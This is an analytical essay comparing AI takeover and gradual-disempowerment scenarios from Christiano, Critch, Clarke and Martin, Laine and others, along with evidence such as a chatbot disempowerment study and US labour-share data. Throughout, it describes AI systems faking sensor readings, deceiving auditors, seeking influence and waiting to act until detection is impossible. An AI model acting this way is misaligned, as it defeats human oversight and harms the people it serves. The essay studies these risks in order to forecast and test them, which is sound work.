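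Institutions have changed because foreigners conquered them, rulers grew old and died, their own members rebelled, or new technology and social change favoured different values. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution run by AI could avoid each of these. It could store its values as complete digital minds, which, unlike a written constitution, can judge new situations. It would keep copies in many places and use error correction, so the stored information would hardly ever change by accident. AI systems would do all the work, so the institution wouldn't depend on staff with their own ambitions.

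The AI systems might still drift away from the original values as they learned. To prevent this, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original mind for each important decision, or ask many copies with slightly different experiences and go with the majority. If each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted to the wrong answer, a majority of five copies will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time, and a majority of eleven about 0.03 percent. Voting doesn't help if all the copies drift in the same direction. In that case the institution could redesign them, keep them away from whatever experiences cause the problem, or, at the extreme, put an end to philosophy.

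To deal with its enemies, the institution would need to start with military and economic dominance. It could then build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, and watch people closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution or settling in space without permission.

The lock-in in this account is possible because the AI systems are aligned with the people who set them up. Permanent loss of control can therefore happen without misaligned AI seeking power, if the institution has bad or inflexible values. This doesn't refute Mau, who was asking about misaligned AI and had set aside cases where the owners are at fault. The account still involves power-seeking, because the institution must aim to stay dominant, but it does so on the founders' instructions.

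This is very different from Part I, though. In the clearest case that Finnveden and colleagues discuss, most of the world's economic and military powers deliberately agree, on a particular date, to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. But Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that stability might need much less effort, or might even arise by default. This could happen once there are no major technologies left to invent, people no longer die of old age, and developers can easily align AI with any goal, as long as AI systems are equally good at gaining resources whatever their goals are.

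Kulveit and colleagues expect governments' AI systems to serve the institution more than any person in it. A gradual story could begin with many governments automating their administration and security forces in this way, and protecting the systems against hackers and anyone plotting a coup. The same protections might later shut out reformers. The AI systems would keep resisting changes to the rules because earlier officials had told them to, even after everyone had forgotten the reason.

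Climate change is a better precedent for an irreversible loss of control than New Zealand. Competition, lobbying and doubt only delayed a response to global warming, while physical processes made the damage permanent. In a gradual AI story, a durable institution could make the loss of control permanent. Collective action problems and deskilling would only have to last until no one outside the institution could change it, rather than for hundreds of years, as Mau's objection assumes.

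Whether people could regain control would then depend on the rules. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the same methods could protect liberal democracy, and that an institution could be permanently committed to making decisions democratically, so that the people living under it could still change course. Anyone telling the gradual version therefore has to explain why so many governments would automate themselves without leaving a way to amend the rules. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an extremely stable institution with a goal they couldn't later change.

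## What happens to people in the end

Christiano ends Part I of *What failure looks like* with humans spreading through the stars, but their values have become just one fairly weak force among many. He ends Part II with widespread destruction and a group of AI systems that people probably can't get rid of. He doesn't say in either part how many people are still alive or how they live. Some readers thought the story ended in extinction, some in subjection, and some in a tolerable life with little influence, and the text is consistent with all three.

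### The version in Vox

In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman quoted several passages from an article about the post on the news site Vox. According to the article, Part I envisions human irrelevance, with people becoming agents of the machines they created, and "doesn't precisely envision human extinction". In its account of Part II, people come to rely on AI systems, the systems fail, and society breaks down. Afterwards, machines that are very good at persuading people remain, and some people still take their advice.

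The article's account of Part I, in which people lose any real ability to steer society but nobody dies, is close to the post's. Its version of Part II is much milder than Christiano's, because people can ignore a machine that gives bad advice, whereas Christiano's systems run companies, police forces and armies. The article explains influence-seeking with the example of a startup founder who has to influence investors and engineers, and concludes that training would produce programs extremely good at influencing people. Christiano meant something closer to natural selection, in which systems that expand their own power end up with more of it. Christiano told Shulman that he should probably change the word "influence", though he preferred it to "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start a debate about what power is.

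Christiano found another mistake of the same kind in the Vox article. In the article, an AI system that cares more about influence gets worse at its job, which makes a terrible failure more likely. Christiano's worry was that a system much more capable than people would end up in conflict with them. Someone who had read only Vox would imagine bad advice and faulty equipment rather than an opponent. But Christiano's own wording encouraged this reading, since he describes the disaster as a cascade of "automation failures".

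### What Christiano had in mind

Shulman wanted the post to be explicit about the ending. In his version, AI systems control every effective army, take over the means of production, and use the universe for their own purposes regardless of what humans say. They might also kill the remaining people, perhaps scanning their brains for information without giving the scanned minds decent living conditions. Christiano conceded that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement for Part II but stood by his image of military leaders whose orders have no effect.

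Christiano gave a different answer for Part I. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by having each system take actions it predicts will lead to videos people find acceptable. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine. Anyone who asked whether robots were killing people would truthfully be told no, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for humans to understand. He wrote that inner alignment failures are the only reason people should worry about their AI killing everyone.

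Shulman replied by quoting an earlier text in which Christiano had argued that an AI trained to make its sensors show good things would find it much easier to control the sensors than to improve the world. Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no company would build an AI with this weakness. Christiano answered that the story only needed people to have *some* AI that behaved well and could help defend them. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve steps that hint at the corruption, and a weaker AI could recognise these hints and give the plan a low score. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

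Christiano then suggested why he and Shulman pictured such different endings. He thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe, so the failures he found most realistic were near misses, in which people had solved enough of the problem to prevent the killing for a long time. Someone who expects things to go badly will find complete failures more realistic. This explains much of why Part I is so mild, but Christiano hadn't said it in the post, so readers couldn't tell that Part I described a near miss.

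Christiano called his closing sentence about the stars the most misleading in Part I because he expected this mild stage to last perhaps a year. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around the sun) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone really cares what happened in 2048 and 2049.

Christiano still defended his focus on the earlier period, partly because people could still act then. He also thought that images of killer robots lead people to underestimate the alignment problem, because they look for an objective that stops an AI from killing everyone and then settle for solutions he considered totally inadequate. And he wanted a description that would be reasonably accurate whatever he believed about a singularity. These are good reasons to spend most of the post on the earlier period, but they don't explain why he left the ending so vague. Shulman thought that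 Christiano's interest in how things go wrong had got in the way of saying where they lead, and a paragraph about the robot takeover would have fixed that.

Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether a takeover needed armies. She could easily imagine AI systems gaining control mostly through persuasion, then eliminating humans only as an afterthought. Everyone might even agree to voluntary "euthanasia" without understanding what it meant. On this view, the persuasive machines in the Vox article could still lead to extinction.

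### Four possible endings

Clarke noticed that people were confused about how bad the final state of Part I would be, and described four possibilities. The table compares each possibility with life today, and the last column shows whether it would count as an existential catastrophe.

| What happens to people | Compared with today | An existential catastrophe, if permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| They become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly die out, as some insects do now | Much worse | Yes |
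| AI cures disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and live in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities | Worse | Yes, on most views |
| They keep some influence, but can use only 1 percent of the resources in space that humanity could have had | Better | Depends on the value of the other 99 percent |
| They lead fairly worthwhile lives, helped by AI systems whose proxies capture much of what people value, with some of those resources unused | Much better | Probably not |

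Clarke thought Christiano had the 1 percent world in mind, but couldn't see why it should be the most likely. It is also the hardest to classify. Suppose, using invented figures, that humanity could eventually have settled 10²⁰ stars but settles only 10¹⁸. If every star is equally valuable, humanity has lost 99 percent of the possible value, which is almost as bad as extinction. But if each tenfold increase in the number of stars is equally valuable, it has achieved 18 of 20 possible increases and lost only a tenth of the value. Someone who mainly cares how people's lives compare with today's might be delighted with this outcome.

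So two readers can agree on every event in the story and still disagree about whether it describes an existential catastrophe. The same problem affects Davidson's story of gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems keep more than 99 percent of what they produce but nobody has to die.

The lives of the AI systems may matter too. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Eli Tyre wrote that in the Part I scenario it "really matters" how much they suffer or enjoy their existence. If the other 99 percent of the stars supported billions of contented artificial minds, many people would consider the loss much smaller. But if those minds were suffering, the outcome could be worse than an empty universe.

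### How much harm a proxy can do

Clarke proposed estimating the severity of Part I by looking at human institutions that already pursue easily measured goals, such as CompStat, the police system behind New York's exaggerated fall in crime.

CompStat at first made American cities much safer. But its figures affected officers' pay and promotion, so officers left crimes out of the records. They also raised their activity figures by targeting people of the same race and age as those committing crimes. Police departments had introduced other successful measures at the same time, so it is hard to know how much CompStat contributed, even to the smaller fall that officers estimated. Clarke, who took these claims from a podcast, found it plausible that the pressure to meet targets had left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat.

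Clarke's other example is "publish or perish", the pressure on academics to publish papers if they want a career. It lowers the value of some research, but universities still produce a lot of important work, and nobody has an obviously better system. He thought it was plausibly beneficial overall.

Outsiders can see what the proxy misses more easily in research than in policing. Other researchers can read a weak paper and ignore it, but when an officer doesn't record a burglary, the files contain nothing for anyone to check.

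An even milder case appears in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post by Grue_Slinky, who doubted that Part I was likely enough to worry about. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best combination of quantities under fixed constraints. He used it to plan his diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

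Dantzig's proxy for a good diet was terrible, but it did him no harm because anyone could see the menu was absurd. The systems in Part I would produce results that looked excellent. Clarke also pointed out that human institutions have checks and balances and some common sense, and that AI systems pursuing a proxy may have neither.

Jan Kulveit raised a more hopeful possibility in the comments under *What failure looks like*, years before he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Human values might be a complicated combination of easily measured goals and detailed models of the world. Good proxies could then represent what people care about, and the result might resemble the best of Clarke's four worlds. Kulveit said he didn't know whether this was true, and that the proxies might stop representing human values as systems grew more powerful.

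### Adding detail to the story

In 2020 Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, summarized Christiano's post and its comments and tried to make the story more concrete. In his version of Part I, the figures for economic output, life satisfaction and Congress's approval rating all rise, but companies don't build anything new, crime continues, and people are miserable, although they believe from the figures that everything is going well.

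Pace added the misery. Christiano wrote that police would create a false sense of security, but also that people really would be getting richer for a while. Knowing that the figures differ from reality isn't enough to determine how bad things are, as the officers' estimate for New York shows. Pace warned that he had probably made the most errors where he emphasised concrete details more than Christiano did.

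He was more cautious about Part I, leaving open whether people would die. If AI systems make sure that security cameras show no murders, he wrote, people might really be safe but still lose control, or the systems might fake the footage and do anything at all to people.

One reader also objected that Pace's name for Part II, "failure by enemy action", suggested human enemies misusing AI, when Christiano was worried about systems that developers misalign by accident. Pace understood the objection but still found the phrase helpfully concrete.

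Christiano had told Richard Ngo that the systems in Part I can plan just as those in Part II can, and that both parts describe AI systems gaining control of humanity's future. Another reader passed on this correction and added that many people had made the same mistake. Pace had described a civilisation run with tools that nobody understands, and Grue_Slinky had similarly taken Part I to be about "special-purpose AI".

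Two comments by Donald Hobson show how much the ending depends on the kind of system. Under *What failure looks like*, Hobson imagined systems only slightly better than those that existed then, which learn by trial and error and can't act outside their assigned jobs. One that controls a city's traffic lights might send drivers round in circles, because moving cars don't count as a traffic jam, but it wouldn't hack the lights of other cities. Hobson expected such systems to be about as well aligned as modern capitalism, unless someone built a superintelligence.

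Commenting under Clarke's essay, Hobson assumed that the systems would eventually become superintelligent and concluded that humans would die out. A police system designed to reduce crime could start with education programmes, then cut lead pollution, and end by rewiring people's brains to make them perfectly law-abiding. Hobson argued that humans are a very specific arrangement of matter, which would survive only if some AI was trying to preserve it. People would die in the crossfire if the AI systems fought, and if the systems cooperated, they would fill the universe with whatever gave them high scores. Hobson allowed that things might first go wrong for decades in the way Clarke described.

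This argument does not settle the question if some AI systems try to keep people alive, which Christiano thought developers could probably arrange. But it shows why correcting the picture in Part I also changes its likely ending. People might live indefinitely alongside badly aimed traffic lights, but they would be much less safe alongside planners that had a use for their land and energy.

### The endings of the later stories

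Critch's Production Web has the more definite ending of the two 2021 stories, because humans die out. In Christiano's story, people have plainly lost all control once AI systems seize the sensors, but the fate of those who don't resist is less clear. Christiano made this ending more concrete by choosing a less typical case. It includes corrupted sensors and killing, which he had told Shulman would come late, if at all, in the kind of failure he considered typical.

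Critch later made extinction central to his work. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which all or almost all humans are killed. Critch and Tsimerman present these scenarios as avoidable and hope that describing them publicly will build support for prevention, since large institutions need some public support before they can act.

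Stories in which people survive are harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe because humanity would permanently lose its potential. This could include both people trapped in addictive virtual realities and people who live better than anyone does today but have no say over 99 percent of the stars.

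## When it would happen and what would be seen first

Christiano gave no dates in *What failure looks like*. He wrote that "there may not be any discrete point" at which people agree that the world has gone off the rails. Anyone who wants to date the loss of control therefore first has to decide which event to count as the loss.

He expected the stage in Part I to last about a year, which is very short for a gradual failure. Most governments face elections only every four or five years, and statisticians often revise a year's economic figures long after it ends. "Gradual" here means that people hand over control in many small steps, which doesn't imply that they have decades to notice.

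Christiano's range of 3 to 30 years in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* has no starting date either. It measures the time from a "kind-of-weird world" to the singularity, so it depends largely on when one starts to call the world weird. The story centres on 3 years. The pace would depend on what is technically possible and on regulation, for example whether rivalry between the United States and China pushes both to adopt AI very quickly. He thought a much faster version would be much scarier, and a much slower one significantly less scary because people would then have time to solve the problems.

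The range is wider than it looks because it depends on when the weirdness begins. Someone who thinks the world became weird in 2023 would expect the singularity between 2026 and 2053, while someone who expects the weirdness to begin in 2030 could wait until 2060 before giving up on the story. But even without knowing the year, people can check whether events happen in the order the story gives.

### Why good news is weak evidence

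The systems in Part I optimise the same figures that people would use to check on them. Christiano included the appearance of prosperity among the things these systems pursue.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is slipping out of human control. Then comes a year of strong economic growth in which surveys find that people are content. If such a year is 90 percent likely whether or not control is slipping, the reader's estimate should stay at 10 percent. An observation ten times as likely if control is slipping as if it isn't would raise the estimate to about 53 percent. Such an observation is hard to find while people can still act on it.

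Zvi Mowshowitz, who had asked whether the post was really about current events, thought there was already evidence of the failures it described. He argued that existing machine learning systems were making the problems of Part I much worse, and that these were already quite bad before machine learning. He doubted that civilisation could still get much that a short feedback loop couldn't measure. He also saw a rough version of Part II in algorithms that gain influence because people pay attention to them, and then gain more. He asked what one should do next if all this had already happened. One reader suggested getting a job at a company that controls an important algorithm. Another, niplav, suspected that the internet had already damaged people's attention and wanted someone to investigate by how much.

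If Mowshowitz is right, the story may describe a chronic condition that societies live with, and expecting a catastrophe would require some further reason. Tobias Baumann's objection that organisations already chase easy measures strengthens this point. He added that companies have always sought influence too, and that others can usually keep them in check to some extent. He thought trouble with hard-to-measure goals was a limitation of current methods, which a general intelligence should be able to overcome, and suggested that it might be best to dispense with "tales of doom" altogether.

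Christiano granted that the weakness is in today's trial-and-error methods and not in AI in general, but he added that overcoming it would, in a real sense, require solving alignment.

That last remark makes the disagreement testable. If Baumann is right, the gap in AI's performance between tasks with quick scores and tasks without them should close as systems become more general, but if Christiano is right, it should stay open until somebody solves a separate problem. Performance on tasks without quick scores is awkward to measure, but a slow and expensive measure would do. Researchers could ask people who took an AI system's advice on a career or a lawsuit whether they still thought it was good two years later, and compare them with people who had a human adviser. They would have to keep those answers out of training, or the systems would learn to get favorable answers.

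### What could prove the story wrong in time

The 2021 story makes several predictions about the period before people lose control. The table sets out what would count against each stage.

| Stage in the 2021 story | What would count against it | Can people check in time? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems defraud investors and auditors, and people find out | Capable systems that could profit from fraud stay honest without penalties | Yes |
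| Fixes work, and the known frauds become rare | The same frauds keep returning despite the fixes | Yes |
| People can no longer evaluate designs and judge only by results | Experts with AI assistants still find faults that someone has planted in new designs | Yes, for a while |
| People can't tell true warnings from false ones | Reviewers can still separate real dangers from invented ones | Yes, for a while |
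| The systems falsify the sensors | Nothing that people would see, since the failure "leaves no trace on any of our reports" | No |

Models that game their graders already fit the first row, at least on a small scale. The second row is less useful because fraud would also decline in a society that had really solved the problem. The third and fourth rows distinguish the two cases best. In Christiano's story, people lose their understanding of the machinery while the results keep improving, whereas in a success story they would still understand it well enough to catch a serious mistake.

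Engineers could measure this by planting a dangerous flaw in one of every ten factory designs and counting how many the reviewers find. If the reviewers found 90 percent in the first year and 40 percent in the third, while the factories' published results looked better than ever, Christiano's account would gain a lot of support. The test stops working when nobody understands the designs well enough to plant a flaw they know is dangerous, which would itself be a bad sign. In the 3-year version of the story, an annual test would also give only about three readings.

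Seeing the signs might not be enough to prevent the catastrophe. At one point in the story, people still understand the economy well enough to shut the new factories down, and many are frightened. They carry on because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant. When the catastrophe comes, it doesn't surprise the experts who think about it.

Jedlička observes that the gradual scenarios he examines all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, with little attention to how societies shape it. His criticism suggests another way the story could be wrong. If a country took back important decisions from AI systems and kept its wealth and military strength for a decade, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's and Critch's accounts of why people can't stop.

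### A scenario with years in it

Rudolf Laine's scenario *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, posted on LessWrong in February 2025, names years. He describes it as "deliberately extremely specific".

Several of its predictions cover the period up to the end of 2026. Companies almost stop hiring new software engineers, and other offices take on fewer beginners. Google DeepMind uses AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Near the end of 2026, disappointment with an unreliable new model helps cause a market correction. The general forecast about mathematics has held up well. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. But these predictions mostly test how well Laine judged the pace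 of change, since AI's ability to prove theorems tells us little about whether people can still overrule it.

The claims about control come later. By the end of the 2020s, many office workers in rich countries spend a few hours a day attending meetings and approving decisions that AI has made. In 2028 the European Union passes a law requiring human involvement in many corporate and government tasks. A few years later, companies admit off the record that the humans in the loop aren't really involved. Around 2030, AI is far better than people at tasks with an easy feedback signal, such as mathematics and programming, but only about as good as they are at long tasks with no clear measure of success. The story puts a date on this gap, which Christiano and Baumann had argued about. Because of the gap, humans still make the real strategic decisions.

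Factories then ship about 40 million humanoid robots in 2033, enough to do the work of 80 million people. All robots together do the work of about 1 billion people in 2035, 15 billion in 2037 and 4.5 trillion in 2040. By then manufacturing output is over a thousand times its 2025 level, and humans "make almost no meaningful decisions about the trajectory of the world". The people who nominally own the machines are getting richer, no longer understand what is happening, and have no reason to stop it.

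*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* gives annual figures for robots but no year in which people lose control. People still have control around 2030 and have lost it by 2040. This is the most detailed timetable for a gradual failure, and it supports Christiano's remark that there may be no discrete point that could be dated.

Laine's scenario also differs from Christiano's stories in its cause. Developers learn by 2027 how to make a model accept changes to its goals, and the AI systems do what people ask, but people still lose control because competition rewards whatever grows fastest. One reader asked why humans would need to understand the world if they could build fully helpful AI. Davidson's objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is similar.

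Another reader complained that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. Laine answered that AI research in the scenario continues at unprecedented speed but sometimes has to wait for expensive experiments, and that by then a lack of intelligence holds back hardly anything. The reader still expected superhuman AI to need only a year or two to build a robot economy that could grow about as fast as grass. If that reader is right, Laine's decade of drift would shrink to something like the brief period Christiano had in mind.

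*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a longer timetable, in a scenario set around 2049. Governments keep rushing to deal with visible emergencies while nobody corrects the slow decline in people's economic role. Over about thirty years, democratic institutions keep their form but lose their substance. Most of the scenario is hard to test in advance because the decline is assumed to be invisible. But investment figures could contradict, long before 2049, its prediction that sectors serving humans will be chronically short of capital compared with those building infrastructure for AI.

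### Measuring how much influence people have

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a number for effective human agency, running from 0 for no meaningful agency to 1 for strong human influence. The number is not yet a working measure, because the paper leaves open how to assess it, how influence is distributed among people, and which decisions they can still contest. A country ruled by a dictator with perfectly obedient AI might score high if the assessor asks whether humans are in charge, but very low if the assessor asks about its citizens. A low score also describes only the moment of assessment, whereas disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their influence.

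*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already ceded authority. It suggests tracking the same systems over time, with methods similar to time-series forecasting.

Such a series could show that officers were rejecting fewer of an AI system's recommendations, but not why. Suppose they reject 20 percent in one year and 2 percent three years later. Either the recommendations have improved or the officers have stopped reading them. Trainers could find out by slipping in recommendations that they know to be bad. If the officers reject nearly all of those, they are still exercising judgement, but if they approve most of them, their authority has become a formality, much as it has for the office workers in Laine's scenario.

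The largest measurement so far is of individuals. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, examines 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They can rarely tell from a transcript what someone really values, so they mainly measure the potential for each kind of harm. For example, an AI system that confirms a user's belief in a conspiracy could distort the user's view of reality.

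A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort the user's view of reality, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean around 76,000 daily. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief and acted on it in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of actions the user regretted or that otherwise went against their values in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent romantic messages that Claude wrote for them and later felt that the words weren't theirs. Sharma and colleagues think these two figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice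 may never tell it.

The potential for harm depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm in one of the three categories, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

Some caution is needed with the rare categories. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 0.076 percent, were rated severe. If the model wrongly gave that rating to one in every 2,000 conversations, a hypothetical rate, about 750 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The study's confidence intervals reflect the size of the sample and would not show such errors.

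Moderate or severe potential also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May, in a different set of conversations where users had chosen to give feedback. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't know what caused it. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. Rating a random sample of all conversations every December, with the same instructions and model, would rule out the first explanation.

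The result most relevant to Part I is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that looked only at approval would have mistaken some of its worst conversations for some of its best. This is a small, real case of an easily measured signal being misleading, and the researchers caught it with a second measure that didn't depend on users' approval. However, that second measure was an AI system's judgement, and in Christiano's story people come to rely on AI auditors whose judgements they can't check. Here people could still compare a sample of the AI's ratings with their own.

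The study doesn't measure whether people are losing control of society. Someone may let Claude write every message to their partner and still vote, strike and choose an employer independently. The researchers describe Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything the study measured.

### Workers' share of American income

Economic statistics relate more closely to the institutions in the gradual stories. Kulveit and colleagues expect money to stop flowing to workers as AI takes over their work. In the United States, workers' pay and benefits fell to a record low of 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received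 less than half of that income.

A longer view makes AI look less important. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also shows a record low, though it uses a different measure, so its level isn't comparable with the 49.6 percent. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, traces the same series back to 63.9 percent in early 2000. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reports that the share has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. More than half of the fall since 2000 had happened by about 2010, over a decade before ChatGPT.

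Still, the share fell by 0.9 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, more than it had lost in an average two-year period since 2000. But a single quarter can be misleading, and corporate profits jumped by $400.9 billion in the second quarter.

There are many other explanations for the fall in workers' share. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, names globalisation and weaker unions alongside automation, and Phillips points to a marked decline in workers' bargaining position over the past five years. The AI boom could also lower the share without replacing any workers. Gross domestic income includes the money that covers wear on machines and buildings, so data centres full of chips that need replacing every few years reduce the share that goes to workers. Large profits for the companies that sell the chips have the same effect.

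To apply the earlier calculation, suppose a record low in 2026 was 60 percent likely if people were gradually losing control and 40 percent likely if they weren't. These figures are invented and perhaps generous. A reader who had put the chance of gradual loss of control at 10 percent should raise it to about 14 percent.

Better evidence would first have to show whether AI caused the fall in workers' share. If it did, the share should have dropped most in the industries where AI does the most work, and companies that adopted AI early should have cut their wage bills, relative to sales, before similar companies that adopted it late. If weak bargaining power is the main cause, the share should have fallen just as much in industries that hardly use AI.

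The second claim, that the fall reduces people's control, matters more for a gradual failure story. Davidson's objection applies here, since profits go to owners, who are also human. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, governments next come to depend less on workers' taxes and then care less about what citizens want. Researchers could check whether countries where wage taxes shrink most as a share of revenue also become less likely to do what voters ask. If workers' share fell to 30 percent while voters raised taxes on profits, spent the money on themselves and could still change their minds, the economic forecast would be right but people would not have lost control.

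### Christiano's dated forecast

Christiano has now made a dated forecast of his own. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that in November 2026, in the first of three public lectures in Toronto, he said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He considers it something like a coin flip if companies develop AI as fast as they can. A week later, in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that would slow them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, but he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

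In Toronto he also said that events in the field over the previous three to six months were roughly what he would expect shortly before something really bad happened. Constantin lists the burst of mathematical results among the things that changed his view. Christiano told Patel that the methods for assessing risk are probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong, so he still doubts that people would recognise the moment.

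Unlike the 2019 post, this forecast can be tested against events. If companies press ahead at full speed until November 2029 and no takeover happens, the odds would shift by about two to one in favour of a sceptic who had put the risk at 2 percent over someone who had put it at 50 percent, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 98 percent chance and the other person gave it 50 percent. If companies or governments slow down instead, the 50 percent estimate no longer applies, and the absence of a takeover by that date will provide little evidence either way.

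But it is a forecast of takeover, which Christiano defined as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and are in control, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the American military. A slow drift could in principle also end in takeover, but the takeover he described to Patel happens through a rapid explosion of intelligence that humans can't control. He had written in 2019 that very fast progress would bring his expectations closer to the caricature he was rejecting. A takeover by 2029 would fit that remark, but it would leave Part I untested, because the slow failure would have had no time to happen.

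## Seven failure stories compared by their assumptions

By the autumn of 2021 there was no agreed way to compare the many stories of AI catastrophe. Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, sorted seven of them by a few basic assumptions. In a second post nine days later, they asked what people, companies and AI systems would have to be like for each story to come true. Sammy Martin introduced both posts in *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*, where he wrote that he and Clarke had been confused for a while about how the stories were related.

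They call all seven "takeover" scenarios, using the word broadly to mean that AI systems with goals people wouldn't want make the most consequential decisions about the future. The systems don't have to seize anything, so Part I of Christiano's 2019 post qualifies, even though it isn't a takeover story in the usual sense.

The stories differ in speed, in whether one AI system or many become dominant, and in the type of misalignment. Speed here refers to whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, so a "slow" story can still be over in a few years.

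| Story | What happens | Speed | Dominant systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | One AI becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's and takes control | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy (Critch's version 1d) | Automated organisations transform the economy within months and divide up the Earth | Fast | Many | Outer |
| Part I of the 2019 post | Systems that pursue measurable proxies gradually gain more influence than people | Slow | Many | Outer |
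| 2021 outer alignment story | Systems trained to make things look good seize the sensors | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Automated companies maximise production until humans die out | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Part II of the 2019 post | Influence-seeking systems take control during a crisis | Slow | Many | Inner |
| Soft takeoff, by Daniel Kokotajlo | One AI among many buys more hardware, improves itself and defeats the rest | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

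Part I, the Production Web and the outer alignment story all have the same entries in the last three columns. Clarke and Martin distinguish them by treating outer misalignment as a matter of degree.

### The sensory window

Clarke and Martin suggest thinking of a training objective as a "sensory window" through which the AI system views the world. The window might consist of a huge set of camera feeds, people's feedback, and figures such as unemployment, inflation and approval ratings. Training favours systems that make the view through the window look good.

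If people judge a police system only by the number of reported crimes, the system can make itself look better by discouraging people from reporting them. If they also check hospital records, insurance claims and interviews with residents, the system has to falsify all of these or reduce crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can falsify any one record undetected 90 percent of the time, and that the records are independent. It would get away with falsifying ten records about 35 percent of the time, and a hundred records about 0.003 percent of the time. But a more capable system that succeeded 99.9 percent of the time with each record could falsify all hundred about 90 percent of the time. Checking many records therefore protects people for a while, but not permanently.

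Clarke and Martin arrange the three slow stories by the width of this window. It is widest in Part I, where the AI systems would need to be very capable before they could kill everyone undetected. Clarke and Martin therefore give perhaps even odds that the systems leave some humans alone, though mostly without power. The window is narrower in the outer alignment story. Systems can fake what it shows earlier, and people are less likely to survive. In the Production Web, the window shows little except output. The companies aren't trying to win people's approval, so they can start using up the water and oxygen as soon as nobody can stop them, and Clarke and Martin consider extinction the only likely outcome.

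A narrower window should also mean more warning shots, because the training penalises fewer kinds of accident. It would take stronger competitive pressure to explain why people in these stories see more go wrong and still carry on. But one of the two added in a comment that the warning shots might never happen. If AI systems could plan far ahead from the start, the factory and its auditors in Christiano's story would both foresee getting caught and wait until they were stronger.

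The Production Web clearly belongs at the narrow end. The order of the other two is harder to defend from what Christiano wrote. *What failure looks like* uses crude measures, such as reported crime and wealth on paper. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people add satellites, corrected audits and a hundred extra cameras, which sounds like a much wider window. Clarke and Martin seem to have worked backwards from the endings, inferring the better objective from the milder outcome. Christiano told Carl Shulman that he had been picturing near misses, which supports their reading to some extent.

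### What a slow story has to assume

The second post compares the stories on four characteristics. Crucial decisions are the choices people must make for the disaster to happen, such as releasing a dangerous system. Competitive pressure is the strength of the incentive to keep deploying AI despite the danger. Takeover capabilities are what the systems must be able to do to take control. The last, which Clarke and Martin call "hackability", is how far people can correct misaligned systems with short-term fixes.

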